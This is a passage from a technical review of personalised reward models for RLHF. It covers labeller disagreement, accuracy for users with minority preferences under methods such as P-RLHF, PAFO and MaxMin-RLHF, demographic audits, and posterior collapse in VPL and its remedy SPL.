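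Gooding and Mansoor (2023) give a possible example of such a pair in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Twenty-two people judged two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States, and they split 11 to 11. Both summaries included the question of whether to revisit places from childhood or see new ones. On another pair, the vote was 22 to 0. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much the two summaries differ in quality. But an 11–11 vote could also come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes, and the count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

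Stiennon and colleagues have better evidence that much of the disagreement was error. The researchers agreed with each other on 65 to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% when they first discussed the pairs. Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a missed factual mistake, more easily than it can change someone's taste, though politeness may explain some of the rise. Some real differences between labellers probably remain, since Park and colleagues found a statistically significant gain from personalisation on the five busiest labellers.

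Contested pairs are still worth including in the training data. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 TL;DR pairs each. The best model was trained on pairs with a full range of agreement, and it beat the one trained only on the least contested pairs. The model trained on the most contested pairs was clearly the least accurate.

To find out whether personalisation is worthwhile, a developer therefore needs to measure how often users disagree and would disagree again if asked a second time. This requires giving the same pairs to several users and giving some pairs to the same user twice. None of the three datasets has both kinds of repeated judgement from real people.

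### Nineteen users, fourteen of them simulated

Some of the study's findings don't depend on realistic users, because one clear example is enough to establish each of them. When preferences are opposed and consistent, a shared reward model fails completely and some personalised ones succeed. The average result can be good even when a user is served badly, and a method designed for personalisation can end up treating all users the same.

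Showing a general relationship between disagreement and gain would take many more datasets, because a measure unrelated to the gain would still put three datasets in the right order one time in six. The three also differ in many ways besides disagreement, including the task, the length of the texts, the amount of data and whether a person or a program made the picks. A cleaner test would vary the disagreement within one dataset, for instance by replacing some users with more similar ones.

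The simulated users are perfectly consistent, which also makes the gains look larger than they would be with real people. If the simulated users reversed 10% of their test picks at random, every difference in accuracy between two methods would shrink by a fifth, so the 14-point difference on PersonalLLM would become about 11 points. If they reversed 25%, it would become 7. These figures leave out the effect of noise in the training data, which would probably hurt individual models most because each learns from only one person's picks.

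Simulated users' preferences may also not match those of real people. Zollo and colleagues gave opinion surveys to 1,000 simulated users, each a mixture of reward models, and found that their answers matched the spread of American opinion better than those of several older language models. The test did not include the eight users in Dong and colleagues' study, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim "a high-fidelity depiction of human behavior" for their own. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs on which progress carried over to practical uses even though telling apart 120 breeds of dog is not a realistic task.

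Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4, the judge in P-SOUPS, with 24 crowdworkers. Both judged a model tuned with ordinary RLHF against an untuned model that had the user's preferences in its prompt. GPT-4, standing in for the users, favoured the prompted model in 62% of the comparisons that had a winner, while the crowdworkers favoured it in 47%. So GPT-4 and people disagreed about which model was better, even though both had the same written preferences.

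The amount of data per user is also unrealistic. In the largest runs, each user supplied roughly 7,000 to 12,500 picks, far more than most people would give a chatbot. A real service might instead have millions of users and only a handful of picks from each. Dong and colleagues' test with new users is closer to this, but even 30 pairs is several times what a typical PRISM participant provided. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) write that it is still unclear how well current personalisation systems work for real users.

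## Measurements of accuracy for minority users

Dong and colleagues had only one minority user, too few to show a pattern. In *PAFO* (June 2026), Zhao and colleagues (not the team that developed GPO) measured accuracy for 90 minority users in two simulated populations. Users with rarer preferences got less accurate predictions, even from reward models designed for personalisation.

### Two simulated populations

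One population, from PersonalLLM, has 100 users, each with 20 preference pairs for training and 20 for testing. Each user is again a weighted mix of ten reward models, but Zhao and colleagues drew the weights so that nearly all of a user's weight usually falls on one model. The 100 users therefore form roughly ten types, with about ten similar users in each. Each pair contains the user's favourite and least favourite of eight answers, so the choices are easier to predict than choices between similar answers.

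To measure how common a user's preferences are, Zhao and colleagues calculate a support rate:

$$S_u = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{a_1}{N-1} + \dots + \frac{a_n}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of preference pairs from user $u$, $N$ is the number of users, and $a_i$ is the number of other users who would make the same choice as $u$ on pair $i$. If 60 of the other 99 users agree with Ana on one pair and 30 agree on another, her support rate is about 45%. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

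The other population has 500 simulated users and comes from DSP, a dataset with five answers to every prompt. One is an ordinary answer, and GPT models wrote the other four in the styles of academia, business, entertainment and literature. Each user always prefers one favourite style to the others. The favourite is academic for 60% of users, business for 25%, and entertainment, literature and ordinary answers for 5% each. The 75 users in the last three groups form the minority.

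Besides accuracy, Zhao and colleagues report three measures of inequality between users. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of users' accuracies divided by the mean. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference in accuracy between two users drawn at random, with replacement, divided by twice the mean. For two users with accuracies of 90% and 50%, the coefficient of variation is 0.29 and the Gini coefficient is 0.14. The third measure is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy against support rate. A slope of 0.5 means that a user whose support rate is 10 points lower has an accuracy about 5 points lower. All three measures can improve because accuracy falls for the better-served users, so they mean little without the accuracies.

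### Accuracy for rare and common preferences

All the models start from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model.

| | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |

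On PersonalLLM, VPL and GPO are less accurate for minority users than a shared model without personalisation. GPO's accuracy for these users is 34%, well below the 50% expected by chance. It seems to have learned the majority's preferences slightly better than the shared model did and applied them to everybody.

Dong and colleagues found almost the opposite, with GPO serving the one minority user best. The amount of data may explain the difference, since each of the eight users in that earlier study supplied thousands of picks, while the whole training set here has about 2,000 pairs. Neither study tested this explanation.

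The shared model's 31% accuracy on DSP is low, but it is about what a good shared scorer should get. A scorer that ranked the five styles by popularity would be wrong whenever a minority user's favourite was compared with an academic or business answer, which is half the time. It would get half of the remaining pairs right, for a total of 25%. VPL and GPO are within 3 percentage points of the shared model for both groups, so they probably treated nearly all users alike. Posterior collapse would produce this result in VPL.

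P-RLHF is more accurate than the shared model for minority users, by 14 points on PersonalLLM and 38 on DSP, while the majority's accuracy changes by less than 2 points. But minority users are still 19 points behind the majority on PersonalLLM and 9 on DSP. The slope on PersonalLLM falls from 0.77 to 0.52, so accuracy is still considerably lower for rarer users.

The minority results on PersonalLLM come from 300 test pairs, so each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points. P-RLHF gets 41 more pairs right than the shared model, which is unlikely to be chance. But the 15 minority users may be copies of only one or two reward models. It is also unclear, as with user 8 in the earlier benchmark, whether those reward models represent a legitimate rare taste or simply score bad answers highly. DSP avoids this problem because its minority styles are known and harmless.

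### Why common preferences dominate

P-RLHF has a separate vector for each user, so it could in principle fit every user's preferences. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the loss, because it averages over all pairs and 85% of them come from majority users. They also suggest that minority users may supply fewer or noisier pairs. That is plausible for real people but can't explain these results, because every simulated user supplied the same number of pairs and chose consistently.

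An example with some noise shows how the average loss can disadvantage minority users. Suppose 85% of users prefer answer A, 15% prefer answer B, and everyone picks their preferred answer 90% of the time. A then gets 78% of all picks, and the shared part of the model learns a score difference of 1.27 in favour of A. The correct difference is 2.20 for a majority user and −2.20 for a minority user, so a majority user's vector has to add 0.93 to the shared difference, while a minority user's vector has to subtract 3.47, almost four times as much.

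Both users have only 20 pairs for learning this correction. Training went through the pairs twice on PersonalLLM and once on DSP. If training stops before a minority user's vector has moved far enough, the model still predicts the majority's choice for that user.

Each minority pick has a larger effect than a majority pick, because a worse prediction produces a larger update. When the model predicts A with probability 0.78, a pick of B changes the score 3.5 times as much as a pick of A. But picks of A are 3.5 times as common, so the effects cancel and the shared score does not change.

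The shared network also learns mostly from majority users which features of an answer matter. If few users care about poetic language, the network may barely represent it, and a user's vector then can't express a preference for it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a DSP user who prefers literary answers and asks for three things a job hunter needs. One answer rhymes, and the other is a plain numbered list. P-RLHF scores the rhyming answer 3.77 points lower, which implies only a 2% probability that this user prefers it.

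### Raising minority accuracy

Zhao and colleagues compared several remedies, all of which build on P-RLHF.

| | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF alone | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| Regularisation | 71.33% | 90.06% | 69.13% | 78.98% |
| Reweighting | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| Minority specialist | 86.67% | 74.47% | 82.73% | 49.41% |
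| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

Reweighting multiplies the loss on minority pairs by a constant, so that mistakes on them count for more. It lowered majority accuracy by 2 points on DSP and did not lower it on PersonalLLM. But Zhao and colleagues tried only constants of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Even 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight only from 15% to 19%, and giving the two groups equal weight would require a constant of 5.7. Among the settings that improved fairness, they chose the one with the best majority accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that mild reweighting does little harm to majority accuracy, but not how much stronger reweighting would help minority users or harm the majority.

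Regularisation, which penalises differences between users in the scores the model produces, had little effect on accuracy for minority users. This isn't very surprising, since a model can produce similar scores for two users while predicting one user's choices much better than the other's.

The developer makes a minority specialist by continuing to train the P-RLHF model on minority pairs alone. Minority accuracy rises by 16 points on PersonalLLM and 13 on DSP, so the language model and the data are good enough to predict these users' choices fairly well. If the developer uses the specialist for all users, majority accuracy on DSP falls to 49%.

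PAFO tries to keep some of the specialist's gain without this loss.

1. Train a personalised reward model on all users. It serves as the majority specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on minority pairs to get a minority specialist.
3. Make another copy of the minority specialist, called the student.
4. For every training pair, take the score difference from the specialist for that user's group and turn it into a probability.
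5. Train the student to match these probabilities and to predict the recorded picks.

Training a model to imitate another model's outputs is known as distillation. The loss in the last step is

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the picks, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}$ measures the mismatch with the specialists, and $\alpha$ divides the weight between them. The student takes a user's learned vector and some of their earlier choices as input, but not their group. For the user with literary tastes, it scores the rhyming answer 0.66 points higher than the list, a probability of 66%.

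PAFO has higher minority accuracy than P-RLHF on both datasets without lowering majority accuracy, which makes it a Pareto improvement, at least in the group averages. Its advantage over reweighting on PersonalLLM is less convincing, at 225 correct minority pairs against 220. Distillation adds only 4 correct pairs there, compared with a version that starts from the minority specialist and then trains on all users' choices in the ordinary way. On DSP, distillation adds 7 points, which is much better evidence that it helps.

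PAFO keeps only about a third of the specialist's gain for minority users. A developer who kept both models and used the right one for each user would get 86.67% for the minority and 89.29% for the majority on PersonalLLM. Zhao and colleagues reject this option because extra models take more resources and because a user's group is often unknown when the system is in use. The extra resources needn't be large, since their training method changes only a small set of added weights. The group is also known for everyone in their tests, because the test users are the same as the training users. The objection is stronger for new users, but PAFO has no learned vector for them either.

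PAFO needs group labels during training, which are easy to get only in simulations. Simulated users can judge any pair of responses, so it is simple to calculate how many others agree. Real people judge only a few pairs each, and rarely the same ones. A developer would have to estimate who belongs to the minority, probably with a model that is least accurate for unusual users. PAFO still beat P-RLHF when Zhao and colleagues set the minority at 10% or 20% of users instead of 15%, so the exact threshold matters little.

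A developer can also intervene earlier, when deciding whose preferences to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with a language model that guesses each person's choices from a written profile. They then spend a limited budget on replacing some of the guesses with real labels. The approximate value of asking a person about one pair is

$$\frac{s}{M}\, w\, (U + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

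where $s$ is the estimated squared error of the guess, $M$ is the number of pairs per person, and $w$ is any extra priority the developer gives that person. $U$ measures how accurate the person's labels are so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the main settings of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\rho = -5$, the same reduction in error counts 2.5 times as much for someone at 0.7 as for someone at 0.9.

With true labels for 20% of the pairs, this method closed 75–86% of the average gap between training entirely on guesses and training entirely on true labels. The people were simulated, so the true labels were synthetic. The method estimates errors by comparing the guesses with those of three other language models. If all the models misjudge an unusual person in the same way, the guesses about that person will seem accurate and the person will get few questions.

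### Reward models for groups

MaxMin-RLHF, from 2024, was an early attempt to protect minority groups. Chakraborty and colleagues motivated it with what they call an impossibility result. For a group that supplies a share $\eta$ of the data, they compare a policy tuned on the group's own reward model with one tuned on the shared reward model. The group's loss from using the shared one is at least

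$$\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\beta^2 L_\pi} \cdot \frac{\epsilon(1-\eta)}{D^2}$$

With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and the other symbols are constants that depend on the policy and on how the model represents answers. The minimum loss is larger when the group is smaller, when its preferences are more distinctive and when the penalty is weaker.

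The theorem proves that a shared reward model can't be optimal for a group with different preferences, but the loss could still be small, so "impossibility" is a strong word for this. The factor $1-\eta$ also at most doubles as a group's share of the data falls from half to almost nothing.

Their experiment with simulated users shows a more abrupt effect.

| Majority users per minority user | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
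|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Accuracy for the minority falls by 22 points when the ratio of majority to minority users rises from one to one to two to one, and by another 7 points when it rises to ten to one. A group that makes up a third of users can therefore fare almost as badly under a shared model as a much smaller group.

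MaxMin-RLHF uses a separate reward model for each group. At every step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy in that group's favour. GPT-4 judged the answers by each group's preferences. For the groups that served as minorities, the MaxMin policy beat the untuned language model in 56–60% of comparisons, while policies based on shared reward models trained with a ten-to-one group ratio won about 45%. But the MaxMin policy seems to have been trained on two groups of equal size. Policies based on shared models trained on equal groups won 52–54%, so MaxMin's lead over them was only 2 to 8 points, on 50 prompts.

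These tests therefore give little evidence about small minorities. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF gives the two groups similar results only once the minority reaches about 20%. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's data. Its estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a group with 1% of the data has ten times the error that the whole dataset would give. Prioritising that group in policy training doesn't help much if its reward model scores responses wrongly.

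The proposed solution uses a shared layer of features with separate weights for each group, much as in LoRe. The table gives the generated text's average score under the minority's true preferences. On film reviews, the minority cares about positive sentiment and, to a lesser extent, brevity. On maths problems, it mainly wants guiding questions and cares a little about correctness.

| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
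|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Policy trained on the true preferences | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing features helps most when the minority is very small. On maths problems, MaxMin-RLHF is better once the minority reaches 15%, presumably because the minority then has enough data of its own and the shared layer becomes a constraint. The experiments also suit sharing, since both groups want brevity in the film reviews and correctness in the maths problems. A minority with nothing in common with the majority would gain less.

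*SharedRep-RLHF* also contains a proof that the error for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't be right for a group with no data, because nothing would determine its weights, and it is hard to reconcile with the lower bound by Park and colleagues.

PA-RLHF, by Gopinadh and colleagues, also trains a separate reward model for each group, but shares nothing between them. The data are 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, who prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. The method clusters the raters by the answers they preferred and fits a simple logistic regression for each cluster.

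| Group label | Shared model | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups falls from 15.9 to 9.6 points, and every group gains. However, each group has 20 raters, so the "majority" group is no larger than the others. This group goes from best-served to worst-served. With a quarter of the raters held out for testing, each group has only about 80 test comparisons, so a 6-point change in the gap could be chance. The experiment shows that separate models can help groups with conflicting preferences, but not how they affect a small group.

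All these methods put each user in one group, but real groups overlap. Someone can be under 30, religious and a non-native speaker. Training a model for every combination of ten such traits would require up to 1,024 models, most with very little data. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead train one policy that takes all of a user's group memberships as input. They prove a guarantee for every group at once, relative to the best fixed mix of answers for that group.

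In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix was worth 1.08 times as much to the worst-served group as what the policy served, compared with 1.28 times for a method that ignores groups. A group with 1% of users still needs a training set 20 times as large as a group with 20% does for the same guarantee. Unlike PAFO, the system also needs each user's group memberships after training.

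### Audits of demographic groups

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025; not the team that developed P-RLHF) tested nine ordinary shared reward models for differences between demographic groups. Using the choices of real PRISM participants, they calculated how often each model agreed with each group's members about which of two answers was better. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates among the groups.

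| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 11.6 points | 16.1 points |
| English proficiency | 4.2 points | 7.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Location | 2.7 points | 5.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 points | 5.8 points | 8.4 points |
| Age | 1.0 points | 3.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Gender | 0.8 points | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |

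When there are many groups, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy tends to be large even by chance, especially if some groups are small. This probably inflates the figures for religion, which has ten categories, some with few participants. One model had a gap of 10.1 points for religion that wasn't statistically significant. But most of the gaps for religion, ethnicity and location were significant, and Li and colleagues found that stated preferences also differed most by these three attributes.

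Unlike personalisation, their remedy, FaRM, makes a shared reward model more neutral between groups without fitting it to any of them. A language model writes pairs of answers to controversial questions from the viewpoints of different groups. A fairness term in the loss trains the reward model to score both answers in a pair equally, and a second term keeps the model's weights close to their original values. A model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy the fairness term perfectly but be useless. For one reward model, FaRM reduced the average gap from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but scores on general tests of chat, safety and reasoning fell by 5 to 11 points.

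Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with American opinion surveys. Some models matched people's opinions much better than others, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. These included people from the American South and people with less formal education, so the best-matched groups aren't always the ones with the most social power. Elle also added a user's demographic traits to the prompt in three formats. This didn't reliably bring the scores closer to the opinions of the user's group, and most models did better without it.

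A demographic audit can entirely miss unfairness to users with rare preferences. Suppose 10% of users in each of two ethnic groups have rare tastes, and a reward model correctly predicts 85% of choices for users with common tastes but only 30% for the others. Its accuracy is 79.5% for both ethnic groups, so the audit shows no gap, even though predictions for one user in ten are mostly wrong. An audit based on preferences can also miss unfairness to a demographic group. A reward model may misinterpret prompts in a dialect and serve speakers of that dialect badly, even though they want the same answers as everybody else. Their support rates would be high, so an audit like the one in *PAFO* would count them as majority users.

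The two kinds of unfairness overlap when preferences differ between demographic groups, as they do to some extent in PRISM, but auditing them requires different data. An audit of demographic groups needs people to disclose their traits, while an audit of rare preferences needs enough choices from each person to show that their tastes are unusual.

### Designs that help minority users

If the minority supplies enough data and the developer can identify its members, a specialist model used only for them gives them the highest accuracy in these experiments without reducing the majority's. With few preference pairs per group, shared features are safer than separate models. If a user's group is unknown when the system is in use, P-RLHF does much better than a shared model, and PAFO or mild reweighting adds a few more points.

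VPL and GPO showed no such benefit with 20 pairs per user, and GPO scored 23 points lower than the shared model for the PersonalLLM minority. A model specialised for the minority would harm the majority in a similar way if it were used for everyone. GPO could still do better with more data, because it served the minority user well in the earlier benchmark.

*P-GenRM* (2026) reports an encouraging result on PRISM, which contains data from real people. Its personalised reward model has an accuracy of 65.32% over all samples and 65.21% when every persona group counts equally, regardless of size. Small groups therefore do about as well as large ones on average. But the same could be true of a shared model on these data, and with an overall accuracy of 65%, the personalised model could still serve many individual users badly.

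## Training runs that fail or vary

A sound method with good data can still produce a bad reward model if the training run goes wrong. Papers often call such failures instability, but they use the word for four different problems.

Training starts from random numbers and reads the data in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. One run might serve Ana well and Ben badly, and the next might do the reverse. A method may also work only if the developer chooses the right settings, such as the weight of a penalty. During training, the user vector can lose all information about the user. Fitting a model to one user can also damage its judgement in other matters, such as safety (the personalisation tax).

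A reward model can look stable in one of these ways because it has failed in another. For example, a model whose scores don't depend on the user vector tends to give nearly the same results in every run.

### Contradictory labels in a shared model

One argument against shared reward models is that users' contradictory choices pull the scores in opposite directions and make training unstable. This is mostly an assertion, and direct measurements are hard to find. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, study systems in which each user's data stay on that user's device. They cite earlier work for the claim that conflicting updates cause instability, and they tune the policy on a central server partly to avoid it.

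Mathematically, disagreement is less of a concern. When people split evenly between two responses, training has a clear target, which is to score both equally, whereas unanimous picks push the scores apart without limit. Contradictory picks do make individual training steps noisier, because even at equal scores each pick pushes the difference one way or the other with half the maximum force, while the pushes from unanimous picks fade as the model improves. Developers usually shrink the steps towards the end of training, which averages out much of this noise.

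*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) comes closest to testing whether disagreement makes results vary more between training runs. Kim and Kim trained shared reward models for simulated users with two or four types of preference, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Accuracy was low, at 57 to 63%, but varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.28 percentage points. On a much smaller dataset about pets, the standard deviation was 0.5 to 2.4 points. This comparison isn't a proper test because it doesn't vary the amount of disagreement while holding everything else fixed.

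In simulated control tasks, a personalised model's accuracy for individual users varied far more between training runs than a shared model's. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) trained each kind of model five times for a robot arm whose four users wanted it to reach different targets. Accuracy for individual users had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points with the shared model and 18 to 36 points with VPL, the personalised model. VPL's average accuracy over the four users had a standard deviation of only 3 points.

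In a kitchen task with two users, VPL's accuracy was 63% for one user and 38% for the other, with a standard deviation of about 39 points for each, while the average across both stayed within about a point of 50%. The average may be so steady because each run favours one user at the other's expense, depending on the random seed. A developer who reports only average accuracy would not notice this. However, each test had only 25 or 30 questions, and in a task with a simulated humanoid, VPL varied barely more than the shared model.

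### Why the user vector stops mattering

VPL can also fail in the same way on every run. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the encoder gives every user almost the same vector and the decoder ignores it.

Kim and Kim give two reasons why training tends towards a decoder that gives the user's vector little weight. First, users' picks are noisy and hard to compress into a vector, so the encoder's early output is unreliable, and a decoder that relies on it predicts worse than one that doesn't. Second, the decoder also receives the whole prompt and answer, from which it can predict many picks without knowing who made them.

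This in turn stops the encoder from improving, because it learns from users' picks only through the decoder. Once the decoder ignores the vector, only the KL penalty still affects the encoder, and that penalty is lowest when every user gets the standard distribution. In Kim and Kim's runs, the encoder's output carried some information at first and then drifted to that distribution. Recovery is then hard, because the decoder can't improve by using an empty vector, and the encoder gets no signal to add information while the decoder ignores it.

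Koo and colleagues found a similar collapse when they moved VPL to separate devices, and they suggest two further causes. With few picks per user, the penalty can outweigh the benefit of fitting those picks. The language model may also already strongly prefer one of the two answers, which leaves little for the user vector to explain. To counter this in one small language model, they switched off the model's own preference at random in half of the training steps, leaving only the user vector to predict the pick.

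### Detecting a collapse

Kim and Kim test for collapse by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in all of a user's preference pairs and giving the result to the encoder. An encoder that has learned anything about preferences should produce a different vector for the swapped pairs than for the originals.

The test was tried on the pet data, in which two types of user disagree only about dogs and cats. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the opposite user's vector had roughly the original mean with its sign reversed, and the spread was unchanged. With an 8-billion-parameter model, both users got the same mean and spread, so the encoder had collapsed. VPL's accuracy on these data was 99.7% with the smaller model and 75.3% with the larger one.

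A second test replaces the user's vector with random noise. In a collapsed model, this barely changes the predicted probability of the user's picks.

Kim and Kim also report the share of the user vector's 1,024 dimensions that are active units, meaning that their mean has a variance above 0.005 across the test data. A share of 0% means that the encoder gives practically the same vector to everybody. A high share doesn't prove that personalisation works, because the vector could be varying with the topics of a user's prompts instead of the user's tastes.

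### Two types of user and four

The main experiments use answers that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user prefers the answer with the higher score on one of these criteria. The data with two user types use only helpfulness and honesty, and the data with four types use all four criteria. The table shows the accuracy of VPL, with its share of active units in brackets, and of Kim and Kim's method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL).

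| Language model | Penalty weight | VPL, two types | VPL, four types | SPL, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.0000003 | 62.0% (0%) | 56.9% (0%) | 61.5% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.000003 | 62.4% (88%) | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.00003 | 62.3% (14%) | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0000003 | 62.5% (0%) | 57.3% (0%) | 61.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.000003 | 62.7% (91%) | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% |
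| 8 billion parameters | 0.00003 | 62.5% (91%) | 57.2% (0%) | 62.5% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every penalty weight and was about as accurate as a shared model, which scored 57.1% with the smaller language model and 57.4% with the larger. Despite the collapse, VPL's accuracy hardly varied between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.22 points.

With two user types, collapse depended on the penalty weight and the language model. The weakest penalty led to collapse in both language models, so an overly strong penalty can't explain those cases. Even where the user vector stayed active, it didn't help to predict users' choices, as VPL did no better than the shared model, which scored 62.3% and 62.6%.

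Scarce data is also a doubtful explanation here. Kim and Kim's standard runs gave the encoder up to eight pairs per user, and none of VPL's dimensions were active on the four-type data. With only two to four pairs per user, 31% were active, but VPL was still no more accurate than a shared model.

Poddar and colleagues had reported much better results on data built the same way. With GPT-2, VPL scored 75% for two user types and 61% for four, while the shared model scored 50% and 53%. One likely reason is that they removed all pairs that every user agreed on. If only disputed pairs remain and both types judge them equally often, a shared model can't do better than 50%. Kim and Kim's shared model scored 62% with two types, so their data most likely included pairs that the types agreed on. The decoder can predict those picks without a user vector, which makes it easier for it to learn to ignore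 the vector. Real users also agree about many answers, so Kim and Kim's data are probably more realistic in this respect.

Kalra and colleagues also report posterior collapse in VPL, but they describe a different fault. In two control tasks, the encoder began to output invalid numbers, and the reward model's training broke down. Giving the encoder fewer comparisons per user often helped. A developer would notice this failure immediately, whereas a model that ignores the user vector still produces plausible scores.

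### Swap-guided preference learning

SPL uses the invented opposite users in training as well as in testing. For every user, the encoder also processes the same pairs with all picks reversed. If $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the mean and log-variance of the user's vector, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ are those of the opposite user, training adds a small multiple of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big)$$

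to the loss. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first term is therefore zero when the two means are opposite, and it reaches its maximum when the encoder gives both users the same mean, as a collapsed encoder does. The second term keeps the spreads alike, with $\eta$ setting its weight. The reasoning is that reversing someone's picks changes what they want but not how much is known about it.

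The bell-shaped distribution in VPL may be too simple to represent several distinct types of user. SPL passes the vector through a flow, which is a series of reversible transformations that can bend a simple distribution into a complicated one. Step $k$ is

$$z_k = m_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + s_k(z_{k-1}, c_s) \odot z_{k-1}$$

where $m_k$ shifts the vector, $s_k$ rescales it and $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. An ordinary flow would give the shift and the scale the same extra information $c$ from the encoder. SPL splits this information with the help of the opposite user's version, $c'$. The half-difference $c_d = (c-c')/2$ changes sign when the picks are reversed, and it affects only the shift. The half-sum $c_s = (c+c')/2$ stays the same and affects only the scale. This helps to keep opposite users apart while the distribution changes shape.

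The last change, adaptive conditioning, is to the decoder. VPL appends the user vector to the representation of the answer. SPL uses the vector to scale and shift that representation, so the vector can change the score a lot when it is clear and very little when it is uncertain.

On the four-type data, SPL's accuracy was between 61.5% and 62.5% at every penalty weight, with 77% to 96% of dimensions active. The altered flow seems to matter most. Replacing it with an ordinary flow lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The term for opposite users raised accuracy from 58.5% to 61.6% with the smaller language model, but by only 0.1 points with the larger one. Adaptive conditioning made little difference with clean data. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices to imitate careless users, SPL still scored 61.4% with adaptive conditioning, compared with 58.1% without it.

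SPL improves on a shared model by 4 to 5 points with four user types, but by only about 1 point with two. With two to four pairs per user, SPL scored 58.1% and the shared model 56.9%. SPL solves the collapse, but it still mispredicts nearly four picks in ten. A much better model should be possible, because the simulated users follow fixed scores. The four types appear to be equally common in the data, and the published accuracies are averages over all of them, so the experiment can't show whether SPL would help a type that makes up only 5% of users.

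### Personalised in name only

A collapsed model is in effect a shared reward model with an unused encoder. New users still compare answers, and the product stores their choices and computes a vector for each user. But everyone gets the same scores, and where users disagree, those scores follow the majority. This probably happened to user 8 in the earlier benchmark.

Posterior collapse is therefore a fairness problem as well as a technical one. Majority users lose little, because the pooled scores already suit them. Minority users spend time on comparisons and give up some privacy, but still get scores that reflect the majority's preferences. They may also wrongly conclude that the system has adapted to them as well as it can. A model openly presented as shared by all users would serve them equally badly, but they would know that it had not been adapted to them.

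Developers can also mistake a personalised model's 62% accuracy for partial success when a shared model trained on the same data scores 62% as well. They can check whether the personalisation works by giving the model another user's vector. If the predictions for Ana are as accurate with Ben's vector as with her own, the personalisation does nothing for her.

### Rewards on different scales

A working user vector doesn't guarantee a fair policy, because the last step of RLHF can introduce its own bias. For example, VPL's raw scores are on different scales for different users. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) deals with a related problem in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular tuning method in which the "group" is a set of answers, not of people.

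In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer gets a reward $R$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

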